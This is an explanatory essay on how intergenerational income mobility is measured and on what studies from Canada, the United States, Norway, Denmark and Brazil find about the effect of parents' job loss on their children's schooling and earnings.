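# How job loss and automation pass poverty from one generation to the next

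## What it means for poverty to pass between generations, and how it is measured

Intergenerational mobility is the degree to which people's adult income or status is independent of their parents'. Where mobility is low at the bottom, poverty passes from one generation to the next, because children who grow up poor tend to be poor as adults. Researchers have documented some link between childhood and adult poverty in practically every rich country. Its causes are harder to identify, because poor parents differ from richer ones in schooling, health, neighbourhood and much else besides money.

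Job loss can help researchers study why poverty passes from parents to children. When a firm closes or a machine takes over a line of work, a family's income can fall for reasons that have little to do with the parents themselves. Economists call workers displaced when they lose a job because the firm closed or cut staff, not because of their own conduct. If the children of displaced workers do worse than they otherwise would have, some of the link between generations must come from what happens to parents at work. How large that part could be depends on how strong the whole link is.

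### Elasticities and ranks

The older measure is the intergenerational elasticity, the percentage difference in children's income associated with a 1% difference in parents' income. A higher elasticity means less mobility. At an elasticity of 0.4, parents who earn 10% more than their neighbours can expect their children to earn about 4% more than the neighbours' children.

However, the elasticity also depends on how income inequality changes between generations. It equals the correlation between the logarithms of parents' and children's incomes, multiplied by the spread of log incomes among the children and divided by the spread among the parents. If the correlation is 0.4 and the spread is the same in both generations, the elasticity is 0.4. If the children's log incomes are a quarter more spread out than their parents' were, the elasticity is 0.5, even though nobody's chance of overtaking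 anyone else has changed.

Estimates of the intergenerational income elasticity can depend heavily on how researchers treat very low incomes. In *Where Is the Land of Opportunity?*, Chetty, Hendren and colleagues (2014) linked the tax records of about 10 million Americans born in 1980–82 to those of their parents, and got elasticities from 0.26 to 0.70 depending on this choice. About 6% of the children had no income in the two years of measurement. Because zero has no logarithm, researchers must either drop these people or assign them an income. This is a problem for research on job loss, where adults without income are the people of interest.

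Using income ranks avoids this problem. Researchers rank people born in the same years by income, from 0 to 100, and rank their parents in the same way. The rank–rank slope is how many places higher a child ranks, on average, for each extra place in the parents' rank. Chetty and colleagues found a slope of 0.341 for the United States, and children's average ranks lay almost perfectly on a straight line from the poorest parents to the richest.

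The average rank is 50 in both generations, so a child's expected rank is 50 plus the slope, 0.34, times the parents' rank minus 50. For parents at the 10th percentile, that gives 50 − 0.34 × 40, or about the 36th percentile. For parents at the 90th, it gives about the 64th. The expected gap between the children is therefore about 27 percentiles, compared with 80 between their parents.

Whether 27 places is a lot is partly a matter of judgment, and an average hides how widely people's outcomes vary. Kenworthy (2025), in *Equality of opportunity*, reports that an American born into the bottom fifth of incomes between the mid-1960s and the mid-1980s had roughly a 30% chance of reaching the middle fifth or higher. If family background made no difference, the chance would be 60%.

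### Better off than whom?

The elasticity and the slope both measure relative mobility, which is how much children's place in the ranking depends on their parents' place. Absolute mobility is whether children end up better off than their parents did, or above a fixed standard such as a poverty line. If everyone's income doubled in a generation and the order stayed the same, every child would be better off than their parents, but there would be no relative mobility. The slope can also fall because children of rich parents do worse, which does not help children of poor parents.

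National income ranks cannot show absolute progress for a whole country, because one child can move up only if another moves down. They can come close to showing it for a single town, whose children barely affect the national ranking. Chetty and colleagues therefore measured upward mobility as the average national rank of children whose parents were at the 25th percentile. Among the fifty largest US areas, it ranged from 35.8 in Charlotte to 46.2 in Salt Lake City. Deutscher and Mazumder (2023), in *Measuring Intergenerational Income Mobility*, confirm that a region can have high absolute mobility and low relative mobility. I expect this distinction to matter most in places that lose their main employer. If a closure pulls a town's middle-income families down towards its poor ones, the slope between parents' and children's ranks may well flatten, and a reader who saw only the slope would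 mistake that for greater opportunity.

Slopes from different samples are not directly comparable. *Conditional Rank-Rank Regression* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an artificial example about the heights of fathers and daughters in two countries. In each country the correlation between fathers' and daughters' ranks is 0.58. A famine then makes the fathers in one country 12 centimetres shorter and changes nothing else, so the correlation within each country is still 0.58. But pooling the two countries lowers the slope from 0.58 to 0.32. Keeping the pooled ranking and fitting a separate line for each country gives slopes above 1, because the shorter fathers are now concentrated in the lower half of the joint ranking and the taller ones in the upper half. Within each country, a narrow range of fathers' ranks therefore corresponds to the full range of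 daughters' ranks.

The same problem arises with income and mass layoffs as with height and the famine. An unusual slope among families hit by closures may reflect only where the fathers landed in the national income ranking. Ranks from the whole population are right for measuring where children end up, as *Nonparametric and Semiparametric Estimation of Upward Rank Mobility Curves* (2025) recommends for comparisons between groups. To measure the strength of the link between parents and children within a group, Chernozhukov and colleagues rank people within that group.

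Smaller measurement choices also change the estimates. Many Indians share the same level of schooling, and for those born in 1985 the rank-rank slope in education is 0.42 if tied people get the lowest rank they share and 0.65 if they get the highest, according to *Inference for Rank-Rank Regressions* (2023). Income estimates need many years of data because one year's income is a poor guide to lifetime income. *Rich Dad, Smart Dad* (Lefgren, Lindquist and Sims, 2012) cites US elasticities of 0.47 with six years of fathers' earnings and 0.61 with sixteen.

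### Unequal countries

Countries with more unequal incomes tend to have less mobility between generations, a pattern economists call the Great Gatsby curve. *Intergenerational Income Mobility around the World* (Muñoz Saavedra and Van der Weide, 2025) found it across 87 countries with 84% of the world's population. *Global Estimates of Opportunity and Mobility* (Ferreira, Peragine and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of each country's income inequality can be traced to unequal opportunities. The share ranges from 18.9% in Denmark to 76.7% in South Africa, with the United States at 41.6%, and it is also higher where incomes are more unequal.

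The curve is less reliable among rich countries. Nybom, Rodríguez Mora and Salvanes (2026), in *Social Mobility in Western Countries*, plotted it for high-income countries and found that a few large, unequal countries with low mobility, such as the United States, the United Kingdom and Italy, account for most of the relationship. It is much less pronounced among the rest. The surveys behind the plot also lack fathers' actual earnings, so the researchers predicted them from education, experience and occupation, which makes each country's estimate noisy.

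Some of the curve may also be arithmetic, since the elasticity rises whenever incomes spread out from one generation to the next. Trends in the US don't fit a simple causal story. Income inequality has grown since the 1970s, yet of the dozen studies of US mobility that Kenworthy lists, nine found no change in the opportunity gap and three found that it widened. He thinks it is probably too early for a confident verdict. Durlauf, Wodtke and colleagues, whose work the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) summarises, found that overall movement between occupational classes was stable for Americans born from 1945 to 1990. But children of professionals and of workers became more likely to stay in the class they were born into, while movement in the middle increased. Even when mobility doesn't change, inequality raises the stakes, because 27 places in the income ranking are worth more money when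 incomes are further apart.

### What parents pass on

The standard theory comes from Gary Becker and Nigel Tomes, in papers of 1979 and 1986. In their model, parents care about their children and their own consumption, so they split their income between the two. Poor parents cannot borrow against their children's future earnings, so they spend less on their children's education, and the children earn less as adults.

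Nybom and colleagues keep this core and add the other things parents hand down. In their version a child's skills depend on talent, which is partly inherited; on the parents' spending; on the parents' own human capital (their education and skills), because educated parents are better at teaching; and on the parents' income once more, as a stand-in for the neighbourhood and schools that money buys access to. The child's pay then depends on those skills, on luck, and on a bonus for having well-off parents, through contacts or through employers who read a good background as a sign of ability. In logarithms it comes to one line:

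child's income = constant + (α + ζ + γ) × parents' income + β × parents' human capital + τ × child's talent + luck

The elasticities are α for spending, ζ for neighbourhood, γ for connections, β for the parents' human capital and τ for talent.

In this model every family spends the same fraction of its income on its children, so a family that loses a fifth of its income cuts that spending by a fifth. The result depends on the model's assumption that families cannot borrow. If they could borrow freely against their children's future earnings, and spending were the only channel, every child would get the same education and the parents' income would stop mattering. Even with free borrowing, children would still benefit from having educated or well-connected parents.

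A layoff changes only one term in that line, the parents' income, and leaves the child's talent and the parents' education unchanged. It should therefore change the child's income by α + ζ + γ. This is less than the total association between parents' and children's incomes, which also includes the effects of everything else that tends to come with a good income.

As an invented example, suppose α is 0.10, ζ and γ are each 0.05, β is 0.20, and talent is left out. Nybom and colleagues' formula for the elasticity a researcher would observe, (α + β + ζ + γ) ÷ (1 + βγ), then gives about 0.40, while the part that responds to money alone is 0.20.

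If a family's income fell permanently by 20% and an elasticity of 0.4 were wholly causal, the child's adult income would be 0.8 to the power 0.4, or 0.915, of what it would otherwise have been, a loss of about 8.5%. If only half of the elasticity is causal, the loss is about 4.4%. A temporary fall in income has a much smaller effect. A family that loses 60% of its income for one year out of twenty loses 3% of the total, which lowers the child's adult income by about 0.6% if half of the elasticity is causal.

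Lefgren and colleagues tried to estimate the causal share using a 35% sample of Swedish sons and their fathers. They split a father's income into human capital, meaning whatever would earn him money in almost any labour market, and luck, such as working at a firm that goes out of business. Income differences due to human capital affect the son through both money and the skills his father passes on directly, while those due to luck affect him only through money. If only money mattered, both kinds of difference would predict the son's income equally well.

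The link between fathers' and children's incomes varies with the source of the father's income. In the Swedish data, the ordinary elasticity was 0.29. It rose above 0.40 when the researchers used only the part of fathers' income that goes with education and similar measures, and it was significantly lower when they used parts that might be pure luck. They conclude that about a third of the Swedish link comes from money, though a rougher method allows for a somewhat larger share. A third of 0.29 is about 0.1, and at that rate a 20% loss of the father's income lowers the child's income by roughly 2%.

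Two older American studies, however, found that a father's education does not predict his son's earnings once the father's income is measured well, which would fit the view that money explains most of the link between their incomes. Lefgren and colleagues reply that education captures only a small part of human capital, so the test is weak. Their reply is fair, but Sweden has cheap education and small income gaps, so money may explain more than a third of the link in the United States.

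The model also has no term for the stress and upheaval that losing a job can bring at home, which could make the effect on children larger than the lost money alone would predict. Nybom and colleagues describe the measured effects of parents' job loss on children as generally negative but not large.

### How much displaced workers lose

The 20% in the example falls within the range of lasting earnings losses found in earlier studies, which Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025) put at 15–25% in *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement*. In the Chicago Fed's *The High and Lasting Costs of Job Displacement* (2024), Kristin Butcher and Ariel Gelrud Shiro followed Americans aged 25 to 55 who lost steady full-time jobs between 1989 and 2019. Their earnings fell by around 60% in the first year. Ten years later, they still earned 25% less than workers who had kept their jobs. The gap was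 36% for those with a bachelor's degree and 18% for those without one.

Estimated earnings losses elsewhere can be much smaller. *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (2023) found that displaced workers earned 24% less than similar workers after one year and 8% less after ten.

Most of the lasting damage from job loss is in pay. The Chicago Fed study found that people ended up in worse-paid jobs rather than working less. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) found much the same in Washington State after the Great Recession, where hourly wages dropped when workers lost their jobs and recovered slowly.

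Losses from job displacement are distributed very unevenly. Hanushek and colleagues studied workers from every firm that closed in West Germany between 2000 and 2005, and found that the most common outcome was a loss of about three months' pay over five years. Roughly a quarter of the workers gained. A minority with very large losses raised the average loss, and characteristics such as age and education did little to predict who would be in that minority. If children's outcomes follow their parents' losses, a small average effect on children could mean no effect in most families and a large one in a few.

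According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), 3.3 million people in the United States lost jobs they had held for at least three years between 2023 and 2025, up by 746,000 from the previous survey period. By January 2026 two-thirds had work again, about the same share as in the previous survey. But only about 49% of those who had moved from one full-time job to another earned as much as they used to, down from 62% two years earlier.

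Family income usually falls by a smaller percentage than the worker's own pay. If the displaced parent brought in two-thirds of the household's income, a 20% cut in that parent's earnings reduces family income by 13%, before any benefits or extra work by the other parent.

### Telling the effect of a layoff from everything else

Displacement isn't random. In the Chicago Fed study, workers whose own parents were in the bottom fifth of incomes were 27% more likely to be displaced in a given year than those with parents in the top fifth. Workers without a degree were 67% more likely to be displaced than graduates. The children of displaced workers would probably have earned less than average anyway, so a plain comparison with the children of other workers can't isolate the effect of job loss. This is the problem of selection.

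The simplest remedy is a matched comparison. For each displaced worker, the researcher finds one or more others who had the same age, education, earnings and kind of employer beforehand but kept their jobs, and compares what happens next. Hanushek and colleagues did this in Germany, partly with "synthetic" controls, which are weighted blends of several workers whose combined past resembles that of the displaced one. Matching can only account for differences recorded in the data. If a firm lays off its least reliable workers first and nobody recorded reliability, the comparison is biased. This is why researchers prefer to study complete closures, in which everyone loses their job.

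Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels, so the towns being compared can have different starting points. Suppose college attendance falls from 40% to 38% in a town with a closure, while it rises from 50% to 53% in similar towns without one. Attendance fell 2 points in the first town and rose 3 points in the others, so the estimated effect of the closure is minus 5 points. This estimate is valid only if attendance would have changed by the same amount in all the towns without the closure. Researchers usually check whether it moved in parallel in the years before the closure. Parallel trends make the assumption more plausible but don't prove it.

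Regression discontinuity compares people just on either side of an arbitrary cut-off. Nybom and colleagues describe research that uses a US tax credit for which eligibility can depend on when a child was born. Families just on either side of the date should be alike in every way except the money, so a jump in the children's later outcomes at the cut-off is the effect of the money. The method can mislead if people know where the cut-off is and shift themselves across it, and the results apply only to those close to it.

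The instrumental variables method relies on an outside event that changes parents' income and affects their children only through that income. Researchers then use only the changes in income that the event caused. Dahl and Lochner did this with the 1990s expansion of a US tax credit for low-paid working parents. If such an expansion raised family income by $1,000 and children's test scores by 2 points, the estimate would be 2 points per $1,000. The method's weakness is that the event may affect children in other ways. This credit goes only to parents who work, so it may also change how much time they spend at home.

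The same condition makes it hard to use layoffs to measure how money affects children. If a father's layoff also makes him depressed or breaks up his marriage, the method counts the resulting harm to his children as an effect of lost income and overstates how much money matters. Trials that give poor families cash avoid this problem, though the effect of gaining money may not be the reverse of the effect of losing it.

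## Fathers who lost jobs in Canada, the United States and Norway

Many Canadian firms closed in the long recession that began in 1982. *The Intergenerational Effects of Worker Displacement* (Oreopoulos, Page and Stevens, 2005) used tax records to follow the children of men who lost their jobs that year. Around the age of 30, these children earned 8–9% less than the children of similar men whose firms had stayed open. Researchers have since found much smaller effects in the United States and Norway, and economists still disagree about how much a parent's job loss reduces a child's later earnings.

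### Closures in Canada

The Canadian records link children to their parents and fathers to their employers. The researchers chose children aged 12 to 14 in 1982 whose father had worked for the same firm since 1978 without claiming unemployment insurance. They treated a firm as closed when it vanished from the records, unless at least 35% of its workers reappeared together at one new firm, which would suggest a reorganisation. By this rule, 509 of 14,857 firms closed in 1982, and 1,541 fathers lost their jobs.

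Before the closures, these men closely resembled the men whose firms survived. Both groups earned about 43,100 Canadian dollars on average in 1978, and their earnings moved together until 1982. A year after the closures, the displaced men earned 30% less than they otherwise would have. Their wives did not earn more, but benefits and other income covered part of the gap, so the parents' combined income fell by less, 13%. After eight years, the men's earnings were still about 15% lower and the parents' income about 8% lower.

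The researchers then compared the children's average earnings from 1995 to 1999. The gap of 8–9% hardly changed when they allowed for the father's earlier income, his industry, the size of his firm and the region. The region matters because a closure can lower wages across a whole town, even for people whose parents never worked at the firm. Children of displaced fathers were also 2.6 percentage points more likely to have received social assistance, Canada's last-resort welfare payment, which about 10% of all the children received. They were almost 2 points more likely to have claimed unemployment insurance, which about 42% of the children claimed at some point, but a difference that small could be due to chance. The results for sons and daughters were similar, though less precise for daughters.

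The children's loss in earnings is larger than their fathers' lost income alone should cause. Displaced fathers' incomes were about 12% lower on average over the years that followed. The elasticity between fathers' incomes and children's earnings in this sample was 0.38, so even if that link were entirely causal, a lasting 12% fall would cut the children's earnings by only about 5%. The researchers also estimate that each dollar off a father's lasting earnings cost his child 34 cents, which they call a very large effect.

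Displaced families were about 4 percentage points more likely to move house in the first few years and slightly more likely to divorce, but neither accounted for any of the children's loss. When the researchers compared children whose fathers had similar incomes after 1982, the gap shrank to about 3%, which is within the range of chance. This suggests that the loss of family income did most of the harm. The evidence is weak, though, because fathers who recovered their incomes may have been unusually capable or determined, which would have helped their children anyway. The 8–9% estimate may also be too high. Only 1,718 of the almost 60,000 children in the study had fathers who lost jobs in a closure.

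Poorer families seem to have suffered most. In the poorest quarter of the sample, children of displaced fathers earned 17% less than they otherwise would have and were 4 percentage points more likely to receive social assistance. The researchers conclude that virtually all the harm fell near the bottom of the income distribution, but their estimates are less clear. The estimated loss was about 10% in the second quarter and 9% in the richest, with an apparent gain in the third, and none of these three estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero. The losses in the poorest and richest quarters were not statistically distinguishable from each other either. The sample also included only fathers who had held the same job for at least four years, so its poorest quarter was poor only relative to other families with steady work.

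The most useful check in the Canadian study looked at children from the same birth years whose fathers lost jobs in 1989, when the children were 19 to 21. If closing firms simply employed fathers whose children were going to earn less anyway, these children should have earned less too. Instead, they earned an estimated 0.8% more, a statistically insignificant difference, even though their fathers' initial losses were nearly twice as large as those in 1982. This makes it hard to attribute the whole 1982 result to the kind of men who worked for failing firms.

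### Seven million American layoffs

*Parental Job Loss and Children's Long-Term Outcomes* (Hilger, 2016) uses US tax data on 7 million fathers' layoffs that happened when their children were between 12 and 29. It compares children by how old they were when their fathers were laid off. A layoff when a child is 18 can affect whether the child is in college at 19, but a layoff when the child is 20 comes too late to do so. Because all the fathers in the comparison were laid off, it avoids the question of whether laid-off men differ from other men.

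The two groups of layoffs still happen in different years or to children born in different years, so Hilger also had to estimate how enrolment would have changed without the layoffs. He measured that change among comparable children whose fathers kept their jobs and subtracted it, a method called difference-in-differences.

In Hilger's full sample, layoffs cut family income sharply but only slightly reduced college enrolment, the quality of the colleges attended and early earnings. Among families with incomes above $40,000, a layoff shortly before the college decision lowered enrolment by about one percentage point. Hilger's preferred explanation is that parents spend little of any extra income on college. He estimates that families with a child in college spend about 5 cents of each extra dollar of annual income on it. At that rate, a family that lost $10,000 a year in income would cut its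 college spending by about $500 a year.

He also examined firm closures and found larger effects, which he attributes to selection: fathers at closing firms differ from other fathers in ways that tax records don't capture. This directly challenges the Canadian result. A closure prevents an employer from laying off only its weakest workers, but workers aren't randomly assigned to firms. If failing firms tend to employ people with worse prospects, their workers' children will do worse on average whether or not the firm closes.

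The timing design is most convincing for layoffs just before and just after the college decision, when a child has lived with the effects for at most a year or two. A job loss at age 12 can affect all of secondary school, and fathers laid off that early are less comparable to those laid off when their children are adults. Small effects on enrolment at 19 also don't rule out harm at school. Stevens and Schaller, in *Short-Run Effects of Parental Job Loss on Children's Academic Achievement*, compared American children with themselves over time and found that a parent's job loss raised the chance of repeating a grade by 0.8 percentage points, or about 15%. These children were not already repeating grades more often before the job loss, as they would have been if family troubles had come first.

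### Norway: no effect on earnings, some effect on grades

In *Job losses and child outcomes*, Bratberg, Nilsen and Vaage (2007) set out to repeat the Canadian study in Norway, which has free universities and high mobility. They followed fathers whose workplaces closed or cut at least 30% of their staff between May 1986 and May 1987. The children were 12 to 15 in 1986, almost the same age as those in the Canadian study. The fathers' earnings fell by less than in Canada and stayed 7–11% lower for the next seven years. Many struggled to find work at first. In 1987, 45% of the displaced men had no employer on record, compared with 3% of the others.

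In Norway, fathers' job losses do not seem to have reduced their children's later earnings. In 1999–2001, when the children were 25 to 30, those whose fathers had lost jobs earned 0.4% less than the others, a difference far too small to distinguish from zero. The results were similar for sons and daughters, and for fathers whose workplaces closed entirely. Bratberg and colleagues suggest several reasons. Norwegian education is free at every level, and the state offers students cheap loans. More Norwegian mothers worked, so a father's pay was a smaller share of the family's income. Education also raises earnings less in Norway than in most countries, so a child who got less of it lost less income.

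A simpler reason not to make too much of the zero is that the expected effect was too small to detect given the study's margin of error. The elasticity between fathers' and children's earnings in this sample was only 0.12, partly because the children were still young. Even if that whole link is causal, a loss of about 9% in fathers' earnings should lower their children's earnings by only about 1%.

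The findings for school grades are different. In *Childhood Shocks Across Ages and Human Capital Formation*, Carneiro, Salvanes and colleagues (2023) studied Norwegian parents who lost steady jobs in closures and mass layoffs from 1989 onwards, and asked at what age children suffer most from a parent's job loss. They compared the children of these parents with children of the same birth year and municipality, whose parents were the same age and had also worked without a break for three years. They made this comparison separately for children who were aged 0–5, 6–10 and 11–16 when the parent lost the job.

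The harm was greatest for the oldest group. Their average grade at the end of compulsory school, at about 16, fell by 10% of a standard deviation, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 46th percentile. They also went on to less selective high-school programmes. A parent's job loss had little effect on these outcomes when the child was between 6 and 10, and a smaller effect than in the oldest group when the child was under 6, but only if it was the mother who lost her job.

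In Norway, grades at 16 decide which high school a pupil can enter, so a bad year at 15 can have lasting consequences. Earnings at age 30 are a fairer way to compare the effects of a father's job loss at different ages, because a loss when the child was 15 has had only a year to wear off by 16, compared with twelve years for a loss at age 4. The drop in earnings was also largest for children who were 11 to 16 when their fathers lost their jobs, though it varied less by age than the drop in grades did. Most of the youngest group had not turned 30 by the end of the data, so nobody knows whether they would catch up with the others.

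Carneiro and colleagues conclude that lost income is not the main way a parent's job loss harms children. A job loss when the child was 14 did more harm than one when the child was 3, even though the earlier loss costs the household more over the whole of childhood, because the parent's earnings stay lower for a decade or more. A mother's job loss also hurt children more than a father's, though fathers usually earn more, and it made no difference whether the parent was the main earner. When the researchers linked their data to mental-health surveys, the results suggested that stress at home was part of the explanation.

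The Canadian study and Bratberg and colleagues looked only at fathers, which matters when comparing countries. If mothers' job losses do more damage in Norway, a study of fathers will miss the larger part of the harm. Rege, Telle and Votruba (2011) also found that parents' job losses harmed Norwegian children, and Bingley, Cappellari and Ovidi (2026), in *When It Hurts the Most*, list their work among the studies that found significant adverse effects.

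A parent's job loss can also change which careers children choose. *Parental Job Loss and Children's Careers* (Huttunen and Riukula, 2019) found no difference between sons and daughters in this effect in Finland. Such changes may be hard to see in average earnings, because a daughter who avoids her father's trade after watching it fail gives up his contacts and know-how but may also avoid being laid off herself.

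### How far the estimates really disagree

Studies of children's adult earnings appear to conflict, with a loss of 8–9% in Canada and none in Norway. *Parental Income Shocks and Outcomes of Disadvantaged Youth in the United States*, by Page, Stevens and Lindo, used a long-running survey of American families and found no average effect of firm closures on the children's later incomes.

However, these estimates come from small groups. The table gives the range of true effects compatible with each estimate at the 95% level, calculated from the published margins of error.

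| Study | Job losses | Children affected | Estimated effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Canada, closures, 1982 | 1,718 | −8% | −15% to −1% |
| Bratberg and colleagues | Norway, closures and large staff cuts, 1986–87 | 2,486 | −0.4% | −4% to +3% |
| Bratberg and colleagues | Norway, closures only | 720 | −1% | −8% to +6% |
| Page and colleagues | United States, closures, mostly 1970s and 1980s | 222 | −0.2% (family income) | −11% to +12% |

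A loss of 2–4% is consistent with every estimate in the table, though there are good reasons why the effect might differ between countries. It is also roughly what the theory would predict if much of the link between parents' and children's incomes were causal. If the true loss were 2–4% everywhere, the Canadian estimate would be too high and the others too low, mostly by chance.

### Selection

In the American survey, Page and colleagues found that children of displaced parents earned about 9% less as adults when displacement included layoffs as well as closures, but the gap almost disappeared when they counted closures alone. The parents had lost about the same share of their income in both cases, so the size of the loss can't explain the difference. The researchers suspect that the workers employers choose to lay off differ from others in ways that also affect their children.

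Hilger found the reverse, with closures giving the larger estimates, and he traced the excess to selection. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because he compared layoffs with other layoffs, which removed most of the bias that worried Page and colleagues. Both suggest that the largest estimated effects tend to appear where the comparison group is worst. The survey had only 222 children from families affected by a closure, so the difference it found between closures and layoffs could also be due to chance.

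Bingley and colleagues used Danish records to measure how much families affected by workplace closures already differed from other families, and how much of the difference remained after careful matching. Before matching, children whose parents' workplaces closed came from families with incomes about 42,000 kroner (about $6,400) a year lower than other families. The researchers then paired each of these children with one of the same age and sex whose parent had similar earnings and years of service, in a similar industry and size of workplace. To check for hidden differences, they looked at children who had already finished compulsory school when the workplace closed. Their maths grades were almost identical to those of their pairs, as they should be if the matching had worked.

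Firms that close do employ poorer families, but a researcher with good records can remove most of that difference. The Canadian study also had good records, and its check on the 1989 closures found no sign of selection. The firms that failed in 1982 may have been different, so selection could still explain some of the 8–9% gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

### The child's age

The Canadian and Norwegian studies of earnings looked at children aged 12 to 15, and the youngest children in Hilger's study were 12, so none of them could have detected harm to small children. Using the American survey, Page and colleagues estimated that children who were under 7 when the job was lost later earned 18% less than those who were older, but the estimate is very imprecise.

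The Danish evidence is again better, but it differs from the Norwegian evidence on the age at which children are harmed most. Bingley and colleagues found the greatest harm among children under 2, who scored 4% of a standard deviation lower in maths at the end of compulsory school. These children were also 1 percentage point more likely to have no grades, which usually means that they had dropped out, repeated a year or moved to a special track, and 1.4 points less likely to enter general upper-secondary school. The effects were smaller for children aged 2 to 5 and absent for those aged 6 to 11.

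A lack of money seems to explain the damage to infants, which was concentrated in families with few savings and large falls in income, and appeared only when the parent who lost the job was the main earner. Ten years later, these families still had much less wealth than others. For adolescents, the Danish results look more like the Norwegian ones. The average effect was small and not statistically significant, but mothers' job losses lowered maths grades by about 3% of a standard deviation, and lost income explained little of that drop.

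A lost job may harm a child through lack of money early on and through stress later. If so, the results for Norway and Denmark may differ because of their schools. Grades at 16 decide which high school Norwegian pupils get into, while Danish pupils' next steps depend mostly on their teachers' recommendations, so adolescents in Norway may have more to lose from a bad year. It is hard to be sure, because the researchers also measured different things. Carneiro, Salvanes and Tominey (2024) give another reason to be cautious about naming a single "worst age". They studied changes in Norwegian households' incomes, whatever the cause, and found broadly similar effects at every stage of childhood, though lasting losses reduced high-school graduation more when they came later.

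### Families missing from the data

All of these studies leave out many of the people most at risk. To be confident that a layoff was bad luck, researchers pick parents with long, steady employment, who are better off than average. The Norwegian study of children's ages covers only the middle and top of the income distribution, and Carneiro and colleagues say they can't tell what happens to children at the bottom.

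The data also leave some people out. The Canadian records include children only if they filed a tax return from a parent's address at least once in their late teens or early twenties. They therefore cover 72% of the relevant young people and miss some who ended up with very low incomes. The comparison of earnings also omits adults with no earnings. Hilger left out children claimed on taxes by only a mother or by more than one man, which removed many families that had split up.

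The studies probably understate the harm if poorer children suffer more, and some evidence, though not strong, suggests they do. In the American survey, poor children whose parents lost jobs in closures had family incomes about 40% lower as adults than other poor children. That figure is based on very few people, and the true effect could easily be half as large. The Canadian pattern and the results for Danish families without savings also suggest that poorer children suffer more.

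The Norwegian grades are the exception, because most of the harm fell on children of educated parents. Carneiro and colleagues suggest that these parents may be less used to setbacks, and that they are more likely to earn above the ceiling on benefits, so the state replaces less of their pay.

### Student aid and the welfare state

If a father's job loss harms his children because the family can no longer afford college, cheap college should protect them. Norway fits this idea, and so perhaps does the United States, where poorer students qualify for more aid, so a layoff can raise a child's grant. But Elizabeth Ananat and her colleagues, whose work Inside Higher Ed reported, compared American states with high and low tuition and found that the price of college didn't change how much job losses reduced attendance. They studied job losses across whole states, which also affect families where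 nobody was laid off, so their finding doesn't settle what happens to the children of one displaced worker.

Norway gives displaced workers more than free tuition. Unemployment benefits replaced 62% of previous pay, and until 2004 they lasted for up to 186 weeks, about three and a half years. Parents receive a monthly allowance for every child, and health care is free. Bratberg and colleagues think this support helps to explain why the children's earnings didn't suffer, though they did not test this explanation.

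Comparing countries gives only limited support to the idea that generous benefits protect children. Hilger found small effects in the United States, where benefits are much less generous than in Norway. The largest estimate came from Canada, whose benefits fall between the two. Generous benefits also didn't prevent lower grades in Norway or harm to infants in Denmark.

The welfare state may affect which children suffer. In Canada and the American survey, the estimated losses were largest in the poorest families, while in Norway they were largest among the educated. This pattern would make sense if benefits protected families with modest pay and did less for those with more to lose. The Norwegian sample excludes the very poorest, so the comparison is only suggestive. A better test would compare displaced parents in the same country who did and did not qualify for unemployment benefits, as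 researchers have done in Brazil.

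## Job loss and schooling in Brazil, with and without unemployment benefits

Brazilians who lose a formal job (one registered with the government) can usually claim unemployment benefit. They cannot claim again if they lose another job within sixteen months, so some parents miss out by a few days. In *The Kids Aren't Alright*, Britto, Melo and Sampaio (2022) used this rule to test whether benefits protect children. They also measured how a parent's job loss affects schooling in Brazil, a middle-income country where many teenagers still leave school early.

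### Matching pupils to their parents' jobs

Brazil's school census records each pupil's name and date of birth and the names of both parents. Brazilians have several surnames, and about half have a full name that nobody else shares, so the researchers could find many parents by name in the national employment records. Of the 45 million pupils in the 2014 census, they linked 37 million to at least one parent.

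They then identified parents who lost their jobs between June 2014 and May 2016 at private firms that had at least 30 workers and dismissed more than a third of them within a year. They paired each with a parent who kept their job at a firm without a mass layoff. The two parents worked in the same state, had started their jobs in the same year, and were similar in age and education, and their children were of the same sex, age and school grade. This produced about 547,000 pairs with children aged 9 to 15. Enrolment had moved in parallel in the two groups for three years before the layoffs.

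The displaced parents' formal earnings fell by 45% over two years. The other parent did not earn more to make up for it, so the couple's formal earnings fell by roughly a third, not counting severance pay or benefits. Some parents found informal work, which the employment records don't include. Judging by household surveys, this work made the loss about 20% smaller for men and 10% smaller for women.

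### More children out of school

Over those two years, the job losses raised the share of children out of school by 0.4 percentage points, from a base of about 6%. The effect was about 1 point for the oldest children. Younger children, whose attendance the law enforces more strictly, mostly stayed in school, but more of them fell behind. Across all ages, the share of pupils too old for their grade, usually because they had repeated a year, rose by 0.5 points from a base of 18%.

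To follow children for longer, the researchers used earlier layoffs, from 2011 and 2012, and families on the government's welfare register, which covers about half the population. Six years after the job loss, enrolment among these children was 1.5 points lower than it would otherwise have been, and the share behind for their age was 1.6 points higher. The enrolment effect rose from 0.4 to 1.5 points partly because these families are poorer, but the harm also grew over time within this group. Brazil's economy was fairly stable in 2011–12, so the recession that began in 2014 can't fully explain the main results.

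Britto and colleagues also used Hilger's method, comparing children by when the layoff came relative to their expected final year of high school. Children whose parents lost their jobs before that year were 1.5 percentage points less likely to reach it, from a base of 62%. When the job loss came three years before, the gap was 2 points.

The effect on average adult earnings may still be small. The researchers cite an estimate that each extra year of schooling raises earnings in Brazil by 12%. Suppose the 15 children in every 1,000 who miss the final year each lose three years of school. They would each earn over a quarter less as adults, but average earnings across all 1,000 would fall by only about 0.4%. This calculation leaves out any harm to children who stay in school but learn less or attend worse schools.

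Selection is unlikely to explain these results, because they were similar when firms closed completely. In those cases, enrolment fell by 0.5 points and the share of pupils behind for their age rose by 0.4 points. The researchers also repeated the comparison for everyone who worked at a mass-layoff firm at the start of the year, including people who kept their jobs or left early because they expected trouble. The effects shrank to about 0.3 points, which makes sense because this group lost less income on average.

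### Poor families and better-off ones

The effect on schooling varied more with parents' income than with any other characteristic the researchers examined. Enrolment fell most in the poorest quarter of families and did not fall in the richest. It also fell more in families with more children and in those where the other parent had no job. The sex, age and education of the parent who lost the job made little difference. *The effects of parental job loss on children's outcomes* (2021), a literature survey, likewise concludes that most of the harm falls on disadvantaged households.

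The researchers also predicted how much each parent stood to lose, using pre-layoff data such as earnings, years in the job, schooling, town and industry. The effect on children's schooling was close to zero where the predicted loss was small, and much larger where it was large.

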